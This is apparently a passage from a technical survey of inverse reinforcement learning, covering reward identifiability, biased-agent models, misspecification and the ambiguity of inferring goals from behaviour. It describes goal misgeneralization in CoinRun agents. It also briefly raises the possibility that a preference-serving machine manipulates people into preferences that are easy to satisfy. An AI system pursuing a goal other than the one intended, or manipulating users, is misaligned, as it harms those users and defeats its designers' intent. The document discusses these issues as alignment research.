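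Few experimenters have this much control, as Amin and Singh acknowledge. In their more realistic setting, the experimenter can only choose from a fixed set of environments. Their greedy method picks the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They tested it in simulation on a 10 × 10 grid where the experimenter could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. They measured the error as the largest mistake on any square.

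| Method | Environments | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Best result from a single maze | 1 | More than 5 |
| Randomly chosen mazes (better of two kinds) | 25 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy choice | 25 | 0.27 |

An estimate that got the 10 right but missed one of the 1s entirely would have an error of 1. Random mazes therefore seem to have been enough to find what the agent wanted most, but not everything it wanted. Their error also stopped falling, while the greedy method's was still going down.

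Two environments can be enough if the agent is noisy in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that follow the maximum causal entropy model, with rewards that depend on the state and the action. They first show what a single environment leaves open. For any numbers v(s) the observer cares to assign as the values of the states, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

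R(s, a) = α ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

This also follows from counting. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find but only n × (k − 1) independent choice probabilities to observe, so n degrees of freedom remain.

Now suppose the observer sees the policies that the same reward function produces in two environments, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂ and transition probabilities P₁ and P₂. Cao and colleagues call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

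w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) w₂(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only when w₁ or w₂ is the same in every state. If the pair meets this condition, the two policies fix the reward function up to a constant. They fix the scale too, because the observer knows α.

Each side of the equation is the change a potential would make to the rewards in one of the environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification fails if a potential in the first environment and a potential in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one.

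In the example with A, B and the goal, watching the agent at discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 is enough to rule out the shaped reward. That reward added 4.5 to A → B, subtracted 5 from B → A, and left staying at A unchanged. To make the same changes at 0.5, a potential would have to be 0 at A, but it would need to be 9 at B to add 4.5 to A → B and 5 at B to subtract 5 from B → A. It can't have both values at B, so the shaped reward can't explain the behavior at both discount factors. Similar arithmetic rules out every other potential except a constant.

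Some changes of environment don't help distinguish the original reward function from the shaped one. Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.9, but the action that used to lead from B back to A now leads to the goal, with its reward unchanged. The original reward function gives 1 for the old route from B to the goal and 0 for the new one, while the shaped function gives −4 and −5. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the agent behaves identically under either function. This happens because A and the goal have the same potential, so shaping adds the same amount to the reward whether the agent goes to A or the goal.

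A change can also be too small to be useful. At discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the two requirements on the potential at B would be 5.06 and 5 instead of 9 and 5. That is still a contradiction in theory, but small errors in the estimated choice probabilities could easily hide it. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations need to be well conditioned, so that small errors in the data don't become large errors in the answer.

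Cao and colleagues show that when rewards depend only on the state, an agent's policy in a single environment can determine them up to a constant, provided that the agent has enough different actions and all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. The states are not all linked for a worker whose day and night shifts alternate whatever he does. Raising the reward of every day shift by the same amount would never change his choices, so they can't reveal whether he prefers days to nights.

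All these methods assume that the objective stays the same from one environment to the next. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes the two policies to two experts who share a reward function. That is a strong assumption about people, and a shared objective is also doubtful for an agent whose goals depend on context. But the assumption is partly testable. According to Cao and colleagues' theorem, a value-distinguishing pair of environments yields either one reward function, up to a constant, or none. If none fits, and estimation error can't explain the mismatch, either the objective changed between the environments or the behavioral model is wrong.

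The later paper *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead selects environments by Bayesian regret, the reward someone would expect to lose by acting on the data so far. The expert demonstrates in environments where even the observer's best available policy has a high expected loss. Regret seems a better criterion than volume for most purposes, because Amin and Singh's method gives the same priority to excluding a reward function that would hardly affect anyone's decisions as to excluding one that would lead to disaster.

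### The coin and the end of the level

A 2021 experiment shows the same ambiguity in a trained agent. It used CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents play levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles that kill it on contact. Its only reward comes from a coin at the far right.

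Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right end" call for the same behavior on every such level. However long it trained on these levels, an agent could not learn which goal its designers meant, and an observer could not tell from its behavior there which goal it had learned. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. The researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases like this, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on.

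How often an agent collects the coin is a poor measure of whether the coin is its objective, because a randomly placed coin is often in the way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time. A baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time, and the difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it, which is stronger evidence about its objective. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that cannot see it would, so those agents may be slightly attracted to it.

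Even with the coin moved, the agent's objective was still ambiguous. Each level ends at a wall, so the agent might have been heading for the wall instead of simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out.

| Candidate goal | Coin at the right end | Coin moved | End wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the right end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
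| Reach the wall | Goes to the right end | Goes to the right end | Stops at the wall |
| Move right | Goes to the right end | Goes to the right end | Goes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Went to the right end | Usually went to the right end | Went through the wall |

The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to its estimates. Someone who inferred the objective from the critic would have chosen the wrong row of the table.

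Other games in the same study separated other pairs of goals. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow color more than shape. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which required a key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

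They also tested, in a small grid world, whether a goal explains such behavior better than an arbitrary rule does. The estimated probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that kept going to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a route and got lost when it started somewhere else.

More varied training can remove the ambiguity before the agent learns the wrong goal. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But an agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region. It is therefore hard to predict how much variety a task needs.

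Langosco and colleagues connect their results to Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability, and the remedy is similar. Researchers list the goals that fit the behavior, work out what the agent would do under each one in new situations, and test it in a situation where those actions differ. This can only separate goals that someone has thought to list. For example, "get as far as possible from the start" also fits everything in the last row of the table, because the agent always starts at the far left. Starting it to the right of the middle would test this goal, because the farthest point would then be to its left.

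## Inferring an objective when the agent's errors are systematic

If an agent makes the same mistake every day, an observer who assumes errors are random will interpret it as a preference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. To avoid this error, the observer has to include the bias in the model of the agent's behavior.

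### A preference that reverses on the way

Suppose a woman walks to lunch along a road that passes a doughnut shop and, two steps farther on, a café. A doughnut is worth 6 to her and a meal at the café is worth 10. She discounts hyperbolically, so that

value = reward / (1 + delay),

where the delay is the number of steps she still has to walk.

| Distance to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
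|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2 steps | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 step | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| At the door | 6.00 | 3.33 |

Three steps before the doughnut shop, she plans to go to the café, but at the door she much prefers the doughnut. The doughnut's reward is 6 and the café's is 10 throughout. Ordinary discounting with a constant factor γ can't produce this reversal, because it makes the café worth 10γ²/6 times as much as the doughnut at every distance.

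Now suppose she buys a doughnut ten days in a row, and the observer assumes random errors with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Under that assumption, someone with her true rewards would give in at the door only 11% of the time. If the rewards were reversed, with 10 for the doughnut and 6 for the café, she would buy the doughnut more than 99% of the time. Ten purchases in a row are about four billion times as likely under the reversed rewards, so the observer confidently concludes that she likes doughnuts better.

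Her behavior also depends on whether she knows about her bias. A naive agent expects to stick to its plan, so it takes the road past the shop and gives in to temptation. A sophisticated agent foresees the change of mind and may avoid the shop. If another road of the same length bypasses the shop, a sophisticated walker will take it to the café, since at the start she values the café at 1.67 and the doughnut at 1.50. If the bypass is one step longer, the café's value drops to 10/7 ≈ 1.43, and she heads for the doughnut. Two people with the same tastes and discounting can therefore take different roads, and a slightly longer road can change where one of them eats.

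### Inferring tastes, beliefs and biases together

Evans and colleagues built both kinds of agent into Bayesian IRL, along with false beliefs. Each candidate in their method is an agent with a utility function, beliefs about the world, a level of random noise, and a type (naive, sophisticated or free of the bias). A delay of d divides a reward by 1 + kd, where the constant k sets how steeply the agent discounts. The method calculates how likely the observed path is under every combination and applies Bayes' rule to all the unknowns at once.

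One test of the method uses a small grid town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut store. In one episode, the agent takes the shortest route to the café but stops at the second doughnut branch on the way. This route is poor for any fixed preference, because the other branch was closer to the start. If the agent knows the town, the method infers that it is either very noisy or naive. A naive agent must value the café more than the doughnut, or it would not have set out for the café, but not by enough to resist the doughnut on the way.

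False beliefs add further possible explanations for an agent's behavior. Another agent that takes a long route to the café may be avoiding the doughnuts, or it may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing that the shop was closed. Its route suggests that it likes noodles if it expected the shop to be open, but reveals nothing about noodles if it knew the shop was closed.

In a set of three episodes, the agent ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The full model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, and a higher one when its prior made high noise less likely. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 27 (54%) also judged that the agent preferred the café. Such a narrow majority is better evidence that counting choices is not enough than that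 the agent preferred the café.

In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of the routes. The three kinds of explanation they gave most often were also the model's three highest-scoring. Temptation scored lower than false beliefs or a preference for one particular branch, because it fits the route only if the utilities lie in a narrow range. Evans and colleagues say the field needs better standards than agreement with human judges, who may share the same mistakes.

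### Agents that cannot plan far enough

An agent can also fail repeatedly because it can't think far enough ahead. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, studied mazes in which locked doors stand between an agent and three colored gems. Each key works only once. In one maze, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, without realizing that it needed to collect two other keys first. It can no longer reach the gem, but a person watching can easily tell which gem it wanted.

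Their model agent searches for a plan by exploring possible states one at a time. It picks a state s to explore with a probability proportional to

exp(−f(s)/noise),

where f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. It gives up after a random number of states, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again. The randomness is in the planning and not in the individual moves, so even a few moves can be strong evidence of a particular plan and goal. The observer keeps many hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does next.

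Tan and colleagues compared the method's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten paths, six of them poor or failed. The method's guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with people's, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with Boltzmann errors. In one maze, the Boltzmann version kept favoring the yellow gem even after the agent had turned back, because it treats errors as random, which makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own moves. This version used a single fixed noise level, so tuning it might have improved its results somewhat.

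The method could also infer the goals of agents whose planning differed somewhat from what it assumed. When five people moved through the gem mazes themselves, it identified their goal 79% of the time from the first three-quarters of each path, compared with 33% for guessing. But in a task where agents stacked blocks to spell one of five words, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the agents used a much cruder estimate of distance than the method assumed.

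*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats how long the agent reasons, its inference budget, as an unknown to be inferred together with its goal. The method assumes that the agent runs a step-by-step reasoning algorithm and stops early. A chess player who always falls for long traps would then be modeled as having a small budget, not as wanting to lose pieces. On routes, human utterances and human chess games, the method matched or beat Boltzmann models. The inferred budgets also correlated with the players' skill, which suggests that they measure something real and don't just absorb whatever the goals fail to explain.

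An agent may know its limits and plan around them. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a captain who values three ports at 10, 5 and 1, and running into sharks at −100. The route to the best port passes close to the sharks. If the captain expects to stray into them more than one time in 22, a safe trip to the second-best port is the better choice, because at exactly one in 22 the risky trip is also worth 10 × 21/22 − 100 × 1/22 = 5. An observer who assumes perfect steering will rule out the captain's true rewards, and watching more voyages will not correct the mistake.

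### When a bias makes the objective easier to infer

One might expect a perfectly rational agent to be the easiest to read. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that this is often false. They used simulated agents because nobody knows a real person's reward function for certain, so there would have been nothing to check the answers against. They started from the formula that a perfect planner uses for the value of a state,

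V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

and changed one part of it at a time.

| Bias | What changes |
|---|---|
| Random errors | The agent favors better actions but doesn't always take the best |
| Illusion of control | The likeliest result of an action seems more certain than it is |
| Optimism or pessimism | Good results, or bad ones, seem more likely than they are |
| Prospect bias | Large gains and losses feel smaller than they are, and losses can weigh more than gains |
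| Peak-seeking | The best moment counts, not the total |
| Low discount factor | Later rewards count for less |
| Short horizon | Rewards more than h steps away don't count |
| Hyperbolic discounting | The agent discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

In 20 random worlds with 64 possible reward functions each, an observer who knew an agent's exact bias watched it for up to 30 steps. Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the observer learned more from the biased agent than from a perfect planner. Strongly optimistic agents were the most informative, but extreme versions of a bias often made inference harder.

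This happens because a biased agent may respond to differences between reward functions that don't change a perfect planner's behavior. For example, a simulated driver had one of four reward functions, which differed in how much it valued speed. When it planned seven steps ahead, it merged between two cars whatever its reward function was. When it planned only three, it left the road to overtake if it valued speed enough, and otherwise merged. The observer typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50% with the three-step driver, compared with 25% with the seven-step driver, which is the same as guessing among four.

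Chan and colleagues also prove that in some worlds a perfect planner's behavior carries no information about its reward, while a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy identifies the reward exactly.

An observer gets these gains only with the right model of the agent. When the agent had some other bias and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, the observer's inferences could be worse than making none. An observer who ignores the behavior gives each of 64 reward functions a probability of 1.6%, and a wrong model can push the probability of the true function far below that. On an icy grid, for instance, a short-sighted agent heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the nearby reward is almost as large as the distant one.

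However, an approximate model of the agent's bias may be good enough. In many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking a short horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse, also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann rationality. But Chan and colleagues say the observer needs a precise model to learn more from a biased agent than from a perfect one.

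### Learning the biases from data

Often nobody knows which type of bias an agent has. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. The student was too optimistic about the time needed, but an observer who blames hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

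Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner, so they needed a further assumption. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in every maze, and tried two ways of narrowing down the planner. The first trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. The second used no known rewards, but started with a network that imitated a perfect planner and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

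The table gives their results for some of the 12 simulated agents. Each score is the reward someone would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The last column gives the scores when an exact planning algorithm replaces the network.

| Agent | Network, assumes perfect planning | Network, assumes Boltzmann | Learned from known rewards | Learned without known rewards | Exact, assumes perfect planning |
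|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Short-sighted | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Random errors only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive, with random errors | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming either perfect planning or Boltzmann rationality. But Shah and colleagues conclude that this benefit is small compared with the accuracy lost by using a network, about 11 percentage points for a perfect planner. That conclusion seems too pessimistic. The exact algorithm did well on agents that made no random errors, biased or not, but it failed almost completely on some that did, and it averaged well below either learned planner. An exact algorithm that allowed for random errors might have done better than all of them, but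 the comparison didn't include one.

A more worrying result in their appendix comes from adjusting the network and the rewards together without starting from a perfect planner. When they moved the walls and kept the rewards, this version predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, more than any other method, but acting on its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact algorithm predicted the fewest moves, 26%, but its inferred rewards earned 98%. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers all the prediction scores. The 2.6% was the same for all 12 agents, which suggests that the inferred rewards barely depended on the behavior and that the predictions came from the network alone.

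### How wrong the behavioral model can be

These experiments tried particular errors in the observer's model. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out in general which errors are harmless. Let f be the observer's behavioral model and g the way the agent really turns its reward function into a policy. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if

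f(R₁) = g(R₂) implies that R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.

Here R₂ is the agent's true reward function and R₁ is a reward function the observer might infer from its policy. "Equivalent" can mean that the two have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order. The definition also requires that inference using f would give an equivalent reward function if f were correct, and that the agent never does anything impossible under f.

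| Observer's model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |

Boltzmann rationality is therefore a much safer assumption than perfect optimality for someone who only needs to know the best policies. But it is not safe for agents like the doughnut buyer, who usually takes the lower-reward option at the door.

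None of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a small error in the discount factor does not guarantee a small error in the inferred reward function, as Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023 that it would. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A model is ε-robust if the inferred reward function is never more than ε from the true one. For all three models, any error in the discount factor, however small, rules out ε-robustness for every ε below 0.5, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

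A small error in the assumed discount factor, γ, can mislead an observer when large rewards nearly cancel. Suppose an errand costs 900 points now and pays 1,000 one step later, at a place the agent may or may not like. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 thinks the cost and the payment cancel exactly, and so takes a refusal to mean the agent dislikes the place. If γ is really 0.89, the errand loses 10 points, and the agent will refuse it even if it likes the place by as much as 11 points. With a cost of 9 and a payment of 10, the same error could hide a liking of only about 0.1 points.

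Assuming the wrong dynamics does similar damage, even if they are wrong for only one action in one state. An observer makes this mistake when it assumes that an agent with false beliefs knows the true odds, because the agent chooses by the odds it believes. If a bet is equally likely to win or lose 1,000 points, but the agent thinks it wins 51% of the time, the agent expects an average gain of 20 points. The observer expects no average gain, so when the agent takes the bet, the observer may infer that it likes gambling.

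Small errors in the observed policy can also lead an observer to infer a very different reward function. With β = 1, an agent that values X at 0.02 more than Y picks X 50.5% of the time, and an agent with the opposite preference picks it 49.5% of the time. Their behavior is almost identical, but their reward functions are as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is robust to small changes in the policy if and only if reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. No model in which the policy varies continuously with the reward meets this condition. Excluding reward functions close to zero doesn't help, because a large reward function can consist almost entirely of potential shaping, which has no effect on behavior. This result is less alarming than the one about discount factors, because the distance between reward functions ignores how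 strong a preference is. In simple choices like this one, the observer is mainly wrong about preferences that hardly matter to the agent.

These are all worst cases. Chan and colleagues considered only 64 reward functions per world, with rewards in just three states, and Tan and colleagues considered at most 20 goals. These limits left little room for huge rewards that cancel, which is probably why approximate models worked fairly well. A rougher behavioral model can therefore be good enough when an investigator has a short list of candidates that includes the true objective. Their 2024 paper leaves open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting.

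### Choosing and checking a model

Every behavioral model will be somewhat wrong, so it is better to fit several and compare them. An investigator can start by listing biases that would produce the recurring error. At least three explanations fit what the doughnut buyer does at the door.

| Explanation | At the door | Ordering by phone from three steps away | At the door, after hearing that the café is open |
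|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers doughnuts and sometimes slips | Doughnut | Doughnut | Doughnut |
| She prefers the café but discounts hyperbolically | Doughnut | Café | Doughnut |
| She prefers the café but thinks it is closed | Doughnut | Doughnut | Café |

If the record includes days when she ordered by phone, the investigator can fit each model to the other days and check which one predicts the phone orders. Holding out random days would not help, because all three models predict another doughnut at the door.

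A flexible model may predict well without using the objective, as the network in Shah and colleagues' mazes seems to have done. To check for this, the investigator can put a different reward function into the fitted planner. If the predicted behavior hardly changes, the planner isn't using the reward. The investigator can also run the whole method on tasks where the agent's objective is already known.

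The investigator should then vary everything that nobody has measured and see which conclusions change. If the agent seems to like the errand at γ = 0.89 and dislike it at 0.9, the data don't show which is true. The same applies to assumptions about the agent's beliefs and the options it thought it had. Freedman and colleagues (2020, cited in Skalse and Abate) found that an observer who is wrong about the available options can make catastrophic errors.

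We can still draw the conclusions shared by every model that predicts well. If the record covers only the doughnut buyer's choices at the door, all three explanations imply that she will buy another one tomorrow, which is all the shop's owner needs to know. They differ on whether she would be glad if the shop closed, so anyone who wants to help her should report that question as unresolved.

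## Why observation alone cannot separate goals from biases

An investigator who compares three explanations of the doughnut buyer's behavior assumes that one of them is roughly right. If the investigator instead allows that she could have any possible bias, he can't learn anything about what she wants from her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this, and they argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

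### Any reward function fits any policy

The setting is favorable to the observer, who knows exactly how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so watching the agent for longer would reveal nothing new. The observer doesn't know the planner p or the reward function R, which takes values between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

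For every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible. The proof takes one line: let p return π whatever reward function it receives. Observation therefore never rules out any reward function. In Bayesian terms, the probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over planners. The investigator can't calculate this without P(p), a prior over planners, and the agent's behavior doesn't supply one.

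A helper that acts on a guess about R may do badly. A policy's regret is the highest total reward available minus the total the policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues (2017) that every policy has a regret of at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function. This follows from comparing a reward function with its negative. The helper's total under one is minus its total under the other, so its two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst possible totals, and at least one of them must be half that gap or more. With two options worth 1 and −1, for example, the largest possible regret is 2. A helper that commits to either option could have a regret of 2, and one that flips a coin has an expected regret of 1.

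### Five explanations of one shopkeeper

Suppose the shopkeeper holds her price on quiet days and cuts it on haggling days. A cut has the same gain and the same cost on both kinds of day, so someone who plans well for profit has no reason to treat the two differently. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, cutting forever, starting on a haggling day, earns her $10 in discounted profit, while holding would earn $18. At least five explanations fit her policy perfectly.

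| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | How to help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows this policy whatever the reward | Nothing helps or hurts |
| Greedy | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for the alternative | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Leave her alone |
| Opposed | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for the alternative | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Get her to do the opposite every day |
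| Weak-willed | Profit | Plans well until a customer haggles | Get her to hold on haggling days |
| Weak-willed, reversed | Minus profit | Acts as the weak-willed planner would for the opposite reward | Get her to cut every day |

Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the indifferent, greedy and opposed ones degenerate. An observer can construct them mechanically from any policy, without learning anything about the agent. Most people would choose the weak-willed explanation, but all five explanations predict the same prices tomorrow.

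In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the problem to one in physics. If two physical theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability, and either works in practice. But as with the doughnut buyer, the choice between explanations of the shopkeeper's behavior matters to anyone who wants to help the shopkeeper, because the explanations imply different ways to help.

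This ambiguity also matters to anyone building a machine that serves people's preferences. Suppose people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. Perhaps they came to want the product, or perhaps the advertisement overrode their judgment without changing what they wanted. Both accounts fit their behavior before and after seeing the advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine might manipulate people even if it assigned the first account a low probability, because manipulation could give them apparent preferences that are very easy to satisfy.

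### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

The greedy and opposed explanations look contrived, so one might hope to rule them out with Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs the pair.

Take the simplest pair that is compatible with the policy. A program that outputs this pair needs only one more step, applying the planner to the reward function, to output the policy. A few further instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, the program wraps the policy in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of 0. For the greedy pair, it gives a reward of 1 if an action is what the policy would do and 0 otherwise, then adds a short loop that picks the highest reward. So

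K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c,

where c is the length of the extra instructions. Reversing a pair is also easy. It requires a minus sign on the reward function and another on the planner, so a reward function and its negative are about equally complex once each has its matching planner.

These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the one-character program "0" outputs the weak-willed pair and every other pair needs an enormous program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which the extra instructions are short. They define "reasonable" exactly for any given limit c on the length of those instructions, but they leave how small c must be to intuition. What makes a language reasonable in general is a long-standing open problem.

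Other ways of measuring simplicity run into similar trouble. A limit on the complexity of the reward function alone favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is 0 everywhere, and a limit on the planner alone favors the greedy and opposed pairs. If the planner and the reward function must be about equally complex, an observer can use the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in the rest. Charging for running time seems more promising, because the greedy planner has to run the whole policy once for every action it considers. But a program can recognize a reward function of this form and run the policy only once. (Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch that proof, and it assumes that the planner can read the reward function's source code.)

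### What is proved and what is only argued

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c of the simplest compatible pair | Proved for reasonable languages |
| A pair and its reverse are within c of each other | Proved for reasonable languages |
| The sensible pair is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones | Conjectured, with informal arguments |

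The conjecture matters because even a small c can change the probabilities a good deal. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a pair's probability. The proved results allow a case in which the weak-willed pair is the simplest and the greedy pair takes 20 bits more. The weak-willed pair would then be about a million times as probable.

Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. They note that real biases are very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to include such detail, but so does a degenerate pair, because the detail shows up in what people buy.

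Their argument from disagreement is better. A sensible pair specifies how far each action falls short of what the agent wants, which the policy alone doesn't determine. Americans and Indians in one study explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and people disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles. This suggests that choosing a sensible pair takes information beyond the policy, but it doesn't show how much. If people's behavior does come from something like goals and biases, the shortest program for the behavior might compute them along the way, and labeling them would take little extra information.

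Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that philosophers and economists have searched for a simple way to derive people's goals from their behavior and haven't found one. They call this indicative, not a proof. The conjecture seems plausible for people, whose brains may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward function, but it is still open.

The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the two minus signs add 5 bits to the reversed pair's description, the weak-willed pair is only 32 times as probable as its reverse. Engineers often write objectives as quantities to minimize, and in a language built around that convention, the reversed pair could be the more probable one.

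In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong says that having preferences is an interpretation of an agent, not a fact about the world. People find the interpretation natural because they share an instinct for reading one another. A commenter, Veedrac, objects that a temperature scale can give hotter things either higher or lower numbers, yet some things really are hotter. This is a good reply to the idea that preferences are unreal, but it doesn't help an observer much. Someone with an unmarked thermometer can find out which way it runs by putting it in boiling water. An observer trying to infer what the shopkeeper wants needs a similar reference point, which the shopkeeper's policy can't provide.

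### Why more environments do not remove this ambiguity

New environments can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, because an observer who knows the planner can predict what behavior each reward function would produce there. If the planner is unknown, a new environment adds behavior to explain but also more ways to explain it. Suppose a price cut now loses $1 that day, and the shopkeeper stops cutting prices. Both the indifferent planner and the greedy reward function can include this change. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore add a third kind of unidentifiability to Amin and Singh's representational and experimental kinds.

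New situations can still separate explanations from a fixed list, though not always. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results. A user with a static bias perceives a success with probability u after a real success and with probability v after a real failure. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

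uμ + v(1 − μ).

With u = 1 and v = 0.5, options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time seem to the biased user to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs, and whose options actually succeed 60% and 80% of the time, will make each sequence of choices with the same probability as the biased user, so observing their choices cannot distinguish the two.

Intervening works better for detecting confirmation bias, in which a user who expects success tends to see failures as successes. In Biechy and colleagues' model, the chance of noticing a failure is at most C(1 − m)ᵖ, where m is the success rate the user expects, C is positive and p is greater than 1. With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects 90% success notices at most 1% of failures. The observer has the user keep trying one option and makes it fail every time. An unbiased user then abandons the option,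 while a user with confirmation bias who was already confident enough will probably stick with it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, with enough forced failures, the observer can tell the two apart as reliably as the observer likes.

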